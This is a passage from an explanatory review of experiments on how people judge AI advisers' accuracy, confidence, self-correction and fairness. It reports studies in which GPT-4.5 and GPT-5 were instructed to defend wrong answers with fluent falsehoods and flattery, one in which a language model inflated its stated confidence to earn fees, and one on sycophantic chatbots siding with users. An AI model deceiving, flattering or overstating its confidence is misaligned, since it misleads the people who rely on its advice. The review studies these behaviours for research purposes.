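Participants were better at telling right advice from wrong when the adviser was a person than when it was GPT-5, although this difference could be due to chance. In the last conversation, human advisers changed people's minds 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong (a d-prime of about 0.8), compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5 (a d-prime of about 0.4). Human advisers were least persuasive when they had to argue for a wrong answer after getting the question right themselves, apparently because most people find it hard to make a good case for something they believe is false.

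### Mistakes and deliberate deception

People who know that an adviser is often wrong may still not know why. After the conversations, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for deliberate deception, and the half-right adviser 4.9 for both. Every wrong answer was deliberate, but participants considered honest mistakes about as likely.

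Participants had little evidence to judge by. An adviser guessing on two-option questions would get four in a row wrong only about 6% of the time, so four wrong answers suggest something worse than guessing. But an adviser who shared common misconceptions could easily do that badly, because the researchers chose the questions partly for being hard. The consent form had also warned participants about some deception, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. In the third experiment, people without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one after conversations, but there was no such difference in the second experiment.

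Users should respond differently to honest mistakes and deliberate steering. A chatbot that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be a good guide to French grammar. But if a company has told its shopping assistant to steer customers towards certain products, they should be wary of everything the assistant recommends, even if it has been accurate about delivery times. Customers who mistake the steering for innocent errors will probably not be wary enough.

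GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were skilled liars, not incompetent advisers. When they had to defend a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations, and did so fluently. They also flattered people. Jones and colleagues found that an adviser that flattered the participant in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of succeeding, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were not.

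A weak model would probably be easier to recognize as incompetent, because its errors would tend to make its explanations worse as well as its answers, as happened with the human advisers. Users might then learn something about its competence without seeing the right answers, and the results for GPT-4.5 would understate how well they can judge a weak model. But a chatbot that writes well can still be wrong about one subject and give a good explanation for its wrong answer, and users of current systems are most likely to encounter that kind of incompetence.

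OpenAI has since replaced both models, and newer ones may show fewer signs that they are defending a wrong answer. GPT-4.5 abandoned about 5% of the wrong answers it had to defend on the questions that the researchers later reused with GPT-5. GPT-5 did not give up its position in any of its 702 conversations. It also flattered people in only 8% of conversations on the same questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, so a user who had learned to be suspicious of compliments would have had less to notice.

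## Does it help when an AI describes its own abilities?

People who can't judge an AI adviser by its answers may rely on how the AI or its maker describes it. A company can publish an accuracy figure, warn about errors, list what its system can do or claim that it is unbiased, and a chatbot can state how sure it is of an answer. Users have to notice such a description and weigh it sensibly, bearing in mind that it usually comes from someone who gains when they use the system.

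### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether an accuracy figure affects how much people trust a simple prediction model. The 1,994 participants, all American online workers, predicted whether one person would want to see the other again after each of 40 speed-dating encounters. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their own.

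Some participants read that the model had been right about 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The figures were true, because the researchers had built a model with each accuracy. They used only encounters on which all four models made the same predictions, so the groups differed only in what they read about accuracy.

Participants who saw a higher stated accuracy switched to the model's prediction more often and reported more trust in it. After 20 encounters, everyone learned how many the model had got right (always 80%) and how many they had got right themselves. After that, the stated accuracy still affected trust, but less. Paying participants 10 cents for each right prediction made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy still mattered to people who had seen the model get everything right, but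 hardly at all to people who had seen it get 55% right.

A sensible person would treat the two sources of information in roughly this way. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is consistent with a claim of 90% accuracy. It would get 11 or fewer right less than once in ten thousand tries, so a person who sees a score of 55% should reject the claim.

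Participants may even have given their own experience too much weight. Yin and colleagues had tested the models on 500 people, and 20 more cases should barely change an estimate based on 500 similar ones. But people often use AI on questions unlike those in the company's test, and then their own experience deserves more weight than its sample size suggests.

Yin and colleagues also found that after individuals saw the scores, they seemed to trust the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. Overstating a model's accuracy may therefore put people off an adviser that would still have helped them.

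### Disclosing that an adviser is bad

Users who expect a lot of AI need an accuracy figure most when the adviser is bad. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether disclosing accuracy protects people who are trying to detect lies. The study used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Participants earned money for identifying the honest contestant in each of five transcripts. After answering, they saw an AI's choice for each one and could keep their own answer or switch.

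The AI's choices came from GPT-4, which had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers selected transcripts that GPT-4 had got right or wrong to create advisers that were right about one, two or three of the five. Some participants learned how accurate their adviser was and others didn't.

| Adviser's accuracy | Accuracy not disclosed | Accuracy disclosed |
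|---|---|---|
| 20% | Participants did worse than on their own | No drop |
| 40% | Slight drop that could be due to chance | No improvement |
| 60% | Participants did better than on their own | About the same improvement |

Each adviser had its own transcripts, so the rows are hard to compare. Participants working alone did worse than chance on the transcripts assigned to the worst adviser, perhaps because the most convincing liars fooled both them and GPT-4. The two columns are easier to compare because people in both groups read the same transcripts.

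Disclosure could only prevent harm from the worst adviser, although the information could also have helped people choose better. If an adviser picks the right contestant 20% of the time, each of the other two contestants is the right one 40% of the time on average. Someone who had chosen the same contestant as this adviser would often have done better to switch, but the experiment didn't allow it.

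To find out why people followed bad advisers, the researchers also asked them how good they expected the AI to be. Participants expected it to do better than the 20% and 40% advisers did, and about as well as the 60% adviser, so telling them the 60% adviser's accuracy changed little. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that trust in AI advisers starts high.

### Choosing among good and bad systems

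A user who learns that an adviser is bad can ignore it or, in practice, choose another. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, economists call the market a "market for lemons", after the slang for a faulty used car. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a small market of this kind with simulated AI systems.

The 330 participants answered 30 questions, ten each on whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each question, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and then found out whether the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. The ten systems were new for every question, so participants couldn't find a good one and stick with it. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of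 the ten were lemons.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw a label giving each system's accuracy in tests, either high (about 90%) or low (about 65%). All good systems had a high label, but so did a third of the lemons, so only a low label showed for certain which kind a system was. The lemons with high labels had done well in tests but performed badly on the participants' questions, as real systems can when a company tests them on unrepresentative data.

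Suppose six of the ten systems are lemons and a participant is considering one with a high label. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is a good system is:

P(good | high label) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3

The 0.4 is the share of good systems, all of which have a high label, and the 0.6 is the share of lemons, a third of which do. The system's chance of answering correctly is then:

2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.15 = 0.65

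The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own, so this participant should delegate. A participant without labels could only pick a system at random, which would be right 45% of the time, and should answer alone. The same calculation for the other two markets gives:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Random system right | System with a high label right |
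|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Labels improved people's choices but didn't change how often they delegated. Participants who saw labels chose lemons less often, and got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten with three lemons and about 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons, the gain was small and could be due to chance.

Participants with labels should have delegated most questions in the market with six lemons and almost none in the market with nine. In both markets, they delegated at about the same rate as participants without labels. They could have worked out the number of lemons because they knew that a third of lemons had a high label, so six low labels among the ten systems meant nine lemons.

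Participants without labels had to learn from the results. They overestimated how common lemons were when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates barely improved over the 30 questions. They delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted much too little, a pattern similar to the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues measured.

A group of 30 participants saw all the information about ten systems, nine bad and one good. This included a second score, for the quality of the data behind each system, which showed them which one was good. They almost always avoided the bad systems, and they got about three more answers right out of ten than people who saw only the systems' names. But they delegated just 57.7% of the questions, although they could have been right 90% of the time by delegating them all. As a result, they each got about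 five fewer answers right over the 30 questions than they could have.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI in general, but the experiment doesn't show which. Across the whole study, participants had some sense of their own ability. People who knew the tasks better delegated less, and those who would have outperformed the available AI systems were less likely to use them for loans and reviews.

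The labels in this market were also more trustworthy than most real ones, because the researchers assigned them by a fixed rule and explained it to participants. AI companies can choose which test results to publish, and a user who doesn't know how often bad systems get good scores can't do the calculation above.

### Warnings that changed little

Most self-descriptions that ordinary users see are vaguer than an accuracy figure. ChatGPT's interface, for example, has carried a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar disclaimer on 508 people in Germany. Participants read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality.

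The disclaimer had no reliable effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but by less than the minimum effect the researchers had decided in advance to count. Participants' general attitude to chatbots mattered far more, with an effect size on trustworthiness of 0.55, compared with 0.07 for the disclaimer. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.4 a large one.

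Fifty-five percent of the participants failed a question about what they had read on the chatbot's data sources. But inattention can't fully explain the results, because leaving these people out didn't change them. The chatbot's answers were also correct, so people who went on believing them made no mistake. To find out whether a disclaimer protects people, researchers would have to test it with wrong answers too.

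People did find the speaker more trustworthy when the same text was attributed to a human scientist instead of the chatbot. In Greussing and colleagues' second study, with 1,059 participants, the scientist scored 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.1.

A more specific warning did only a little better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 British adults watched an AI assess 15 skin lesions for signs of melanoma. For each lesion, they saw the AI's estimate, a score for how reliable the estimate was and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. They then rated how much they trusted the assessment and how accurate they thought it was.

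Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. The shortest gave no examples. Three showed examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth also warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's assessment of the lesion.

Participants noticed the warning, but it had little effect on their overall trust in the system once the researchers controlled for how readily people trusted AI to begin with. People who got the warning rated individual assessments somewhat differently from people who got the shortest introduction, though not consistently. Ratings also got no more accurate over the 15 lesions, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which assessments were right.

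Ventura and colleagues conclude that the lesions people saw mattered more than the introduction. The AI's performance varied across five sets of lesions. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's actual performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But this gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same trust rating, because the AI's performance varied. In the ratings themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%.

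The warning was true, but participants could do little with it. It didn't include the AI's error rate, and since participants hadn't taken the photos, they couldn't tell which ones might have caused errors. The labels in Erlei and colleagues' market were useful because they distinguished some bad systems from the rest. A disclaimer that appears under every answer can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

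### Showing what an AI can do

Companies also advertise how many things an AI can do. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes people think an assistant is better at its job. They had 270 American Reddit users read a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. The panel offered either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check, and its header stated the number of functions. For about half of the participants, the panel also explained why it had produced its output.

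Of the participants who saw three functions, 96% noticed them, and the group considered the assistant more versatile. But they did not reliably consider it more intelligent, able or honest, or more concerned for their interests. The explanation did not reliably change any of these ratings either.

People were reasonable to draw no conclusion, because an assistant with three functions isn't necessarily more accurate than one with a single function. However, the estimated effects on perceived intelligence and ability were positive, and Mao and colleagues might have confirmed a small effect with more participants. They also showed people the assistant only once, on a single page, and measured their opinions of it rather than their use of it.

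### When an AI says how sure it is

Even an honest accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are wrong, but a confidence score might. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) first asked whether an AI with informative confidence scores can be more useful than a more accurate AI, then tested whether people can learn to read such scores.

The 110 participants watched 100 three-second animations of dots in four colours and judged which colour was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence score, could revise their own answer, and learned the right one. Each participant worked with one of five assistants. The researchers measured how informative an assistant's confidence scores were by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 50% if the scores are useless and 100% if they separate right answers from wrong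 ones perfectly.

| Assistant's accuracy | How informative its confidence was | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People did as well with the last assistant as with the best of the others, although it was right less often than any of them and slightly less often than the people it was advising. They did significantly better with it than with the first three assistants. Its confidence showed almost perfectly when to ignore it. Someone who followed it whenever it was right and otherwise relied on their own answer would be right this often:

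0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 ≈ 0.81

Participants came within about three points of this. For the fourth assistant, the same calculation gives 84%, and participants fell about six points short. These ceilings assume that people's mistakes were unrelated to the assistant's.

The first assistant's confidence didn't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Copying every answer would have made them right 66% of the time, and they did about that well.

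The advantage depends on the user knowing something about the question. In the researchers' mathematical model, a person who has almost no chance of finding the answer alone should follow the AI however unsure it is, so they should pick the most accurate assistant. A person who is often right alone can take a low confidence score from the AI as a reason to trust their own answer.

Li and Steyvers calculated confidence scores for a large set of openly available language models from the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. Some models' scores were much more informative than others'. More accurate models tended to have more informative scores, but there were exceptions, so a user who picks the most accurate model won't necessarily get the most informative scores.

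### Why an AI's confidence may drift from the truth

The researchers generated the confidence scores in that experiment, and nobody stood to gain by inflating them. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) modelled an AI agent that earns a fee whenever someone uses it, even if it fails. A user can do a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay the agent to do it, which is less of a burden but may fail. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports either high or low confidence.

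Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to the user, doing it herself costs her $40 in effort, and the agent charges $10. She nets $60 by doing the task herself and an average of 100p − 10 dollars by delegating it, where p is the agent's chance of success, so she should delegate if p is above 70%. Suppose also that half of the tasks are easy, and that the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If its reports are honest, she will delegate only the easy tasks and gain an average of $20 on each compared with doing them herself.

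Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in their two-round game, meaning that an agent whose only goal is to earn fees can always do better by misreporting its confidence. If the user expected honest reports, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a high report. The agent could then report high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without harming its reputation. A user who understood this would not expect honesty.

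The agent's reputation is what restrains it. The user doesn't know whether she is dealing with an agent that always reports honestly or one that is out for fees, and a failure after a high report makes her more suspicious. If one failure is enough to lose her trust, a bluff on a hard task earns the agent a fee now but has an 80% chance of losing it the next one. Bluffing on every hard task pays if:

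value of this fee > 0.8 × value of the next fee

An agent that cares equally about both fees will therefore bluff every time. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It doesn't stop completely, because the user would then blame failures on bad luck, and bluffing would be safe again.

An agent with an excellent reputation has even less reason to avoid bluffing, since the user will forgive a failure. Where reputation does limit bluffing, the agent bluffs more often when the user believes it is more honest and able.

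The user also sees how well the agent does only when she delegates, so an agent can avoid a visible failure by reporting low confidence. In theory, an agent could even report low confidence on a task it would probably do well, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. Otherwise, she would take a report of high confidence as the better sign.

The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. It bluffed less often than the theory predicts. This may be because, when it estimated future payments, it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate and how much of its reputation it would keep after a failure.

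In the example above, that much bluffing would make the reports worthless. After a high report, the chance that the task was easy would be about 64%, and the agent's chance of success would be:

0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.20 ≈ 0.65

This is below 70%, so the user would do best to ignore the agent and do everything herself. She would then miss the $20 she could have gained on each easy task, even though she knew that the agent bluffed. Across the cases the researchers examined, a user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would still suffer about 71% of that loss.

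Users who see the results can learn to correct for an AI that inflates every score equally. But if the AI bluffs by putting hard tasks in the same category as easy ones, users can't learn from its reports which are which, however many they see.

The effect also appeared on real multiple-choice maths questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. It answered 73% of them correctly. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82%. In the game, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Its confidence also became a weaker guide to which answers were right. When asked directly, it was on average 29 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but only 14 points more confident in the game. Among answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, accuracy fell from 87% when asked directly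 to 74% in the game.

These results show that a language model can respond to an incentive to exaggerate, but not how often commercial chatbots do so. The experimenters described the game to the model and used a mathematical rule to simulate the user. Chatbot companies often charge a subscription instead of a fee for each task. Arghal and colleagues argue that an AI could develop similar habits without anyone intending it, because developers train models on human ratings, which can reward flattery and deception.

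### When an AI corrects itself

An AI can also give people information about its reliability by admitting a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After small talk about food and daily life, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, participants read a correction from Drew, from another chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or on a web page.

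All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but they had different effects on Drew's standing.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Web page | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and some said Drew had made a mistake in good faith. Those who felt more connected to Drew changed their belief about the false claim more, but only if Drew made the correction.

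Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction is the only one of the three methods that repairs an error without harming the chatbot's credibility, but their design doesn't quite support this. They measured credibility only at the end and had no group in which the chatbot, Drew, made no mistake. Drew may therefore have lost some credibility in all three groups and lost the least when it corrected itself.

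It is also unclear whether people should trust a chatbot more for correcting itself. An AI that catches its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't, other things being equal. But Drew's mistake and correction were both scripted, and participants could not tell the scripted correction from a real one. They also could not know how many other mistakes Drew had left uncorrected.

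## Can people tell a fair adviser from an unfair one?

An adviser can be right most of the time and still treat people unfairly. A chatbot that helps landlords choose tenants might recommend only people who go on to pay their rent, but pass over many equally reliable people with foreign names. The experiments on competence don't show whether landlords would notice, because people can rarely detect unfairness from a single answer.

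### Why unfairness is harder to see than error

Suppose a company's chatbot advises managers on promotions. Each manager has to choose between a man and a woman who are equally good overall, but one has more experience and the other has better recent results. Four managers get this advice:

| Manager | Chatbot recommends | Reason it gives | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daniel | More experience | Maria, who has better results |
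| 2 | Tom | Better results | Aisha, who has more experience |
| 3 | Ruth | Better results | Peter, who has more experience |
| 4 | Carl | More experience | Helen, who has better results |

Every recommendation comes with a good reason, and a manager who checks the facts will find them correct. But the chatbot tends to emphasize experience when the man has more of it and results when his are better. Suppose it recommends the man in 70 of every 100 such cases, while a fair chatbot would recommend him in about 50.

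A manager who sees one case learns almost nothing about whether a chatbot is fair. If she starts out thinking that it is equally likely to be fair or biased in this way, a recommendation of the man raises the chance of bias from 50% to only 58%. If she sees 20 cases and it recommends the man in 14, she still has weak evidence, because a fair chatbot would favour men at least that often about 6% of the time. If she sees 100 cases and it recommends the man in 70, she could be almost certain it is biased, because a fair chatbot would recommend 70 or more men in fewer than one in 10,000 such sets.

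Seeing the results did the most to help people judge competence, but it doesn't help them judge fairness. Daniel was a good candidate, so he will probably do well in his new job, and his manager will count the advice as right without ever finding out how Maria would have done.

Researchers get around this problem by comparing many cases that differ in only one respect. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 study in which CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks from employers than CVs with Black names. An employer could have had many reasons for ignoring any one of these CVs, so the pattern appeared only in the totals.

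### Judging by the data or by the results

A user who can't collect many cases might instead look at the system's training data. AI systems pick up patterns in that data, including accidental ones. If most of the happy faces in the data are white and most of the sad ones are Black, a system that learns to read emotions may treat race as a sign of happiness.

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested whether people can anticipate such a problem. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes their three experiments, in which 769 people looked at prototype systems for recognising facial expressions. In the first experiment, the training data had the skew just described. In the second, the data left out some racial groups, so participants might see only white faces. The third compared both kinds of skew with their opposites and with a balanced set, and included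 equal numbers of Black and white participants. In each experiment, participants said whether they thought the system treated every racial group equally.

Most participants noticed no bias in any of the experiments. They started to notice it when the system made biased mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions but reading white people's correctly. After seeing such mistakes, they judged the system by its results and ignored the training data.

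In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model's terms, the skewed data was a relevant cue that participants could see, but they either didn't detect it or didn't draw the right conclusion from it. Their answers don't show which, because someone could notice that all the sad faces were Black without knowing that this affects what the system does.

Judging a system by its results is reasonable, since skewed data does harm only by producing bad results. But the researchers showed participants how the system performed on both groups. Someone who uses it on their own photos sees results for only one face, and if that person is white, those results would mostly be correct.

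In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People have good reason to watch for harm to their own group, which makes them useful for noticing when an AI treats them badly. However, many people use AI advice to make decisions about others, and a recruiter who follows a biased recommendation, for example, usually isn't the one harmed by it.

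### Choosing between candidates with a biased adviser

Wilson and colleagues tested how a biased adviser affects hiring decisions by asking 528 Americans to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner and sales engineer to housekeeper and usher. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally well qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations indicated each candidate's race.

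Participants did the first round without advice. In the next three, which came in random order, a simulated AI gave balanced recommendations in one round, moderately biased ones in another and severely biased ones in the third. For each participant, both sets of biased recommendations either followed common stereotypes about race and status or went against them. The moderately biased adviser favoured one group about three quarters of the time, and the severely biased one recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

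Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who chose only qualified candidates had to favour one group. The table shows the researchers' model estimates of how often participants picked more white than non-white candidates.

| Adviser's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
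| Usually favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no adviser or a balanced one, and the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. With a moderately biased adviser, their choices favoured one group about as strongly as its recommendations did, and any difference could be due to chance. With a severely biased adviser, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time for high-status jobs, whichever group it favoured.

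These results show that people pass on an adviser's bias, but they are weaker evidence that people can't recognise it. The researchers had made the four qualified candidates as similar as possible, so participants had little reason to prefer one over another, and following a recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie. The severely biased round also didn't look very suspicious by itself, because a fair adviser who picked two of the four at random would choose two white or two non-white candidates one time in three. Participants saw only one such round, and at most one more with a milder bias in the same direction.

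The researchers also didn't ask whether participants thought the adviser was unfair. To hide the study's purpose, they told participants it was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time. Some participants may not have been reading closely. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, and the researchers left those rounds out.

About half of the participants rated the quality of the recommendations as good. But even those who rated it as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the adviser recommended only non-white candidates than when they had no adviser.

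### Do training and knowledge help?

Some employers try to reduce discrimination by having staff take an implicit association test. In Wilson and colleagues' version, people press keys to sort words and pictures linked with racial groups and with high or low status. Someone who sorts faster when one key stands for both white people and high status is thought to associate the two.

Some participants took the test before screening the CVs and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about race and status, such as Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. The order of the two tasks had a significant overall effect, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant. The figure also describes which candidates people chose in general, so it doesn't show that the test made them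 better at spotting or resisting a biased adviser. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices.

Knowing more about AI might help people rely less on biased advice. In *The Effects of Judge's AI Literacy and Bias Blind Spot*, Heimbach, Ruthsatz and Mueller (2025) ran a pilot experiment in which participants acted as HR managers deciding on promotions, with advice from a biased or an unbiased algorithm. People with higher AI literacy relied less on the biased advice. People with a larger bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, relied on it more, which the researchers had not expected.

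This result is promising, but it comes from a pilot, and the researchers couldn't assign literacy at random. People who know more about AI may also be better educated or more careful, and they may rely less on biased advice without having recognised the bias. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people who had read about AI in hiring, or had hired people themselves, chose differently from others. But they measured this knowledge with simple three-point questions, so they could easily have missed a difference that a proper literacy test would detect.

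### Looking for unfairness on purpose

Participants in the CV experiment had no reason to look for bias. People who do look for it may be better at detecting it, especially if someone has already added up the cases for them.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard that does this for an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They worked with invented data on 10,000 candidates and put common biases into it, so they knew what users should find. The dashboard scored the algorithm's treatment of each group in four ways:

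- Group balance compares how often the algorithm suggests a vacancy to members of a group with the average for everyone.
- The impact ratio divides a group's rate by the rate of the most favoured group, and a result below 0.8 usually counts as a sign of discrimination. In the promotion example, the ratio for women would be 30 / 70, or about 0.43.
- Consistency measures how often similar candidates get the same result.
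- What-if fairness measures how often a result would change if a candidate's gender, say, were different.

The 70 participants, half of them HR employees and half job seekers, each chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and tried to name the group that the algorithm treated worst. Forty-two named the right group. Only four named the wrong one, and most of the other 24 gave vague answers, such as "gender" instead of "female".

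People who spent longer on the tasks were more likely to succeed, but those who understood the dashboard better were not. Participants' understanding was poor, with a median test score of 40% before using the dashboard and 43% afterwards. They could still find the worst-treated group because the dashboard displayed the scores plainly. Verheyden and colleagues warn that people who can do this may still go wrong on harder tasks, such as deciding which of the four measures matters most. How well people thought they understood the dashboard correlated more strongly with how familiar they already felt with fairness measures than with their test scores. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers.

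So most people can recognize a pattern of unfairness once someone has collected the cases and done the arithmetic, but chatbot users have to do both themselves. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants could ask whatever they liked and flag any problems they found. They had 551 conversations, about two each, mostly on subjects from their everyday use of chatbots.

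Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any problems. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

Searching for bias and finding none should have reassured them very little. Suppose a biased chatbot gives a visibly unfair answer to 2% of questions. Someone who asks it ten questions has an 82% chance of seeing no unfair answer. If they initially thought there was a 50% chance that the chatbot was biased, finding nothing should reduce that only to about 45%.

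Participants who found a problem had even less reason to think the chatbot fairer than before. But the researchers measured trustworthiness in general, and participants may have found the chatbot more useful than they had expected. That is a reason to trust its competence, but not to think it treats people alike. Tolsdorf and colleagues think participants relied on surface cues, particularly performance and usefulness. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* adds a professional tone, quick answers and source citations. A chatbot could have all of these and still give different advice to men and women.

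Participants also tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. Tolsdorf says that people's lack of a systematic method probably matters most for subtler harms such as implicit bias. A better method, borrowed from the CV studies, would be to ask the same question twice, changing only a name. This is much easier with a chatbot than with an employer. But a chatbot's answers to the same question often vary, so a user would have to repeat the test many times to be sure that the name made the difference.

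### Seeming impartial

An adviser can also be unfair to one side of an argument, as when a chatbot is given only one person's account of a quarrel with a friend and simply agrees with it. Although agreement is sometimes a useful clue that an adviser is competent, in a quarrel it can be a sign of partiality.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied whether people notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic version had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other version had hidden instructions to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. In a second experiment, 804 people imagined being in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply that treated their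 actions as either justified or unjustified.

After talking to the sycophantic version, people were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted its morality and ability 8% to 9% more.

Participants wrote their impressions of the AI in their own words. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to find comments that called it objective, fair or unbiased. These appeared in 7% of the reflections on the sycophantic AI and 8% of those on the other AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They call this analysis limited and exploratory, since people may have thought the AI was objective without writing it down.

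Neither version was objective, because the researchers had told one to side with the user and the other to side against the user, whatever the story. Participants who called the second version objective may have reasoned that a chatbot that criticised them must be impartial. That would be a fair inference about a person, since people usually find it easier to agree with someone than to criticise them, but this chatbot was following an instruction.

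Participants did have one useful clue, because the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user who knew to look for this could have learned something about the AI's fairness from a single conversation, which is rarely possible with bias between groups.

The later version of the study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment with 801 people, who also rated how objective the adviser was. Those who rated it more objective were more strongly affected by a sycophantic reply. Believing that an adviser is objective may make people less careful with its advice. The influence could also run the other way, because someone who is easily convinced that they are right will probably think an adviser that agreed with them was objective.

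Some people assume a machine is impartial before they have seen it do anything. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of AI-led interviews, one participant suggested that AI could reduce the bias that arises when an interviewer and an interviewee have something in common. Another thought the bot had added its own slant. Several participants based their opinions on beliefs about how such systems work rather than on what happened in the interview.

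People seem much less willing to believe a machine is impartial when it judges them and its owner vouches for it. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment by Baumler and Piercy (2025) in which nearly 250 people took part in an online job application and were accepted or rejected. They learned that an algorithm, a hiring manager, or a manager using an algorithm had made the decision. Who made the decision did not by itself affect how fair they thought it was.

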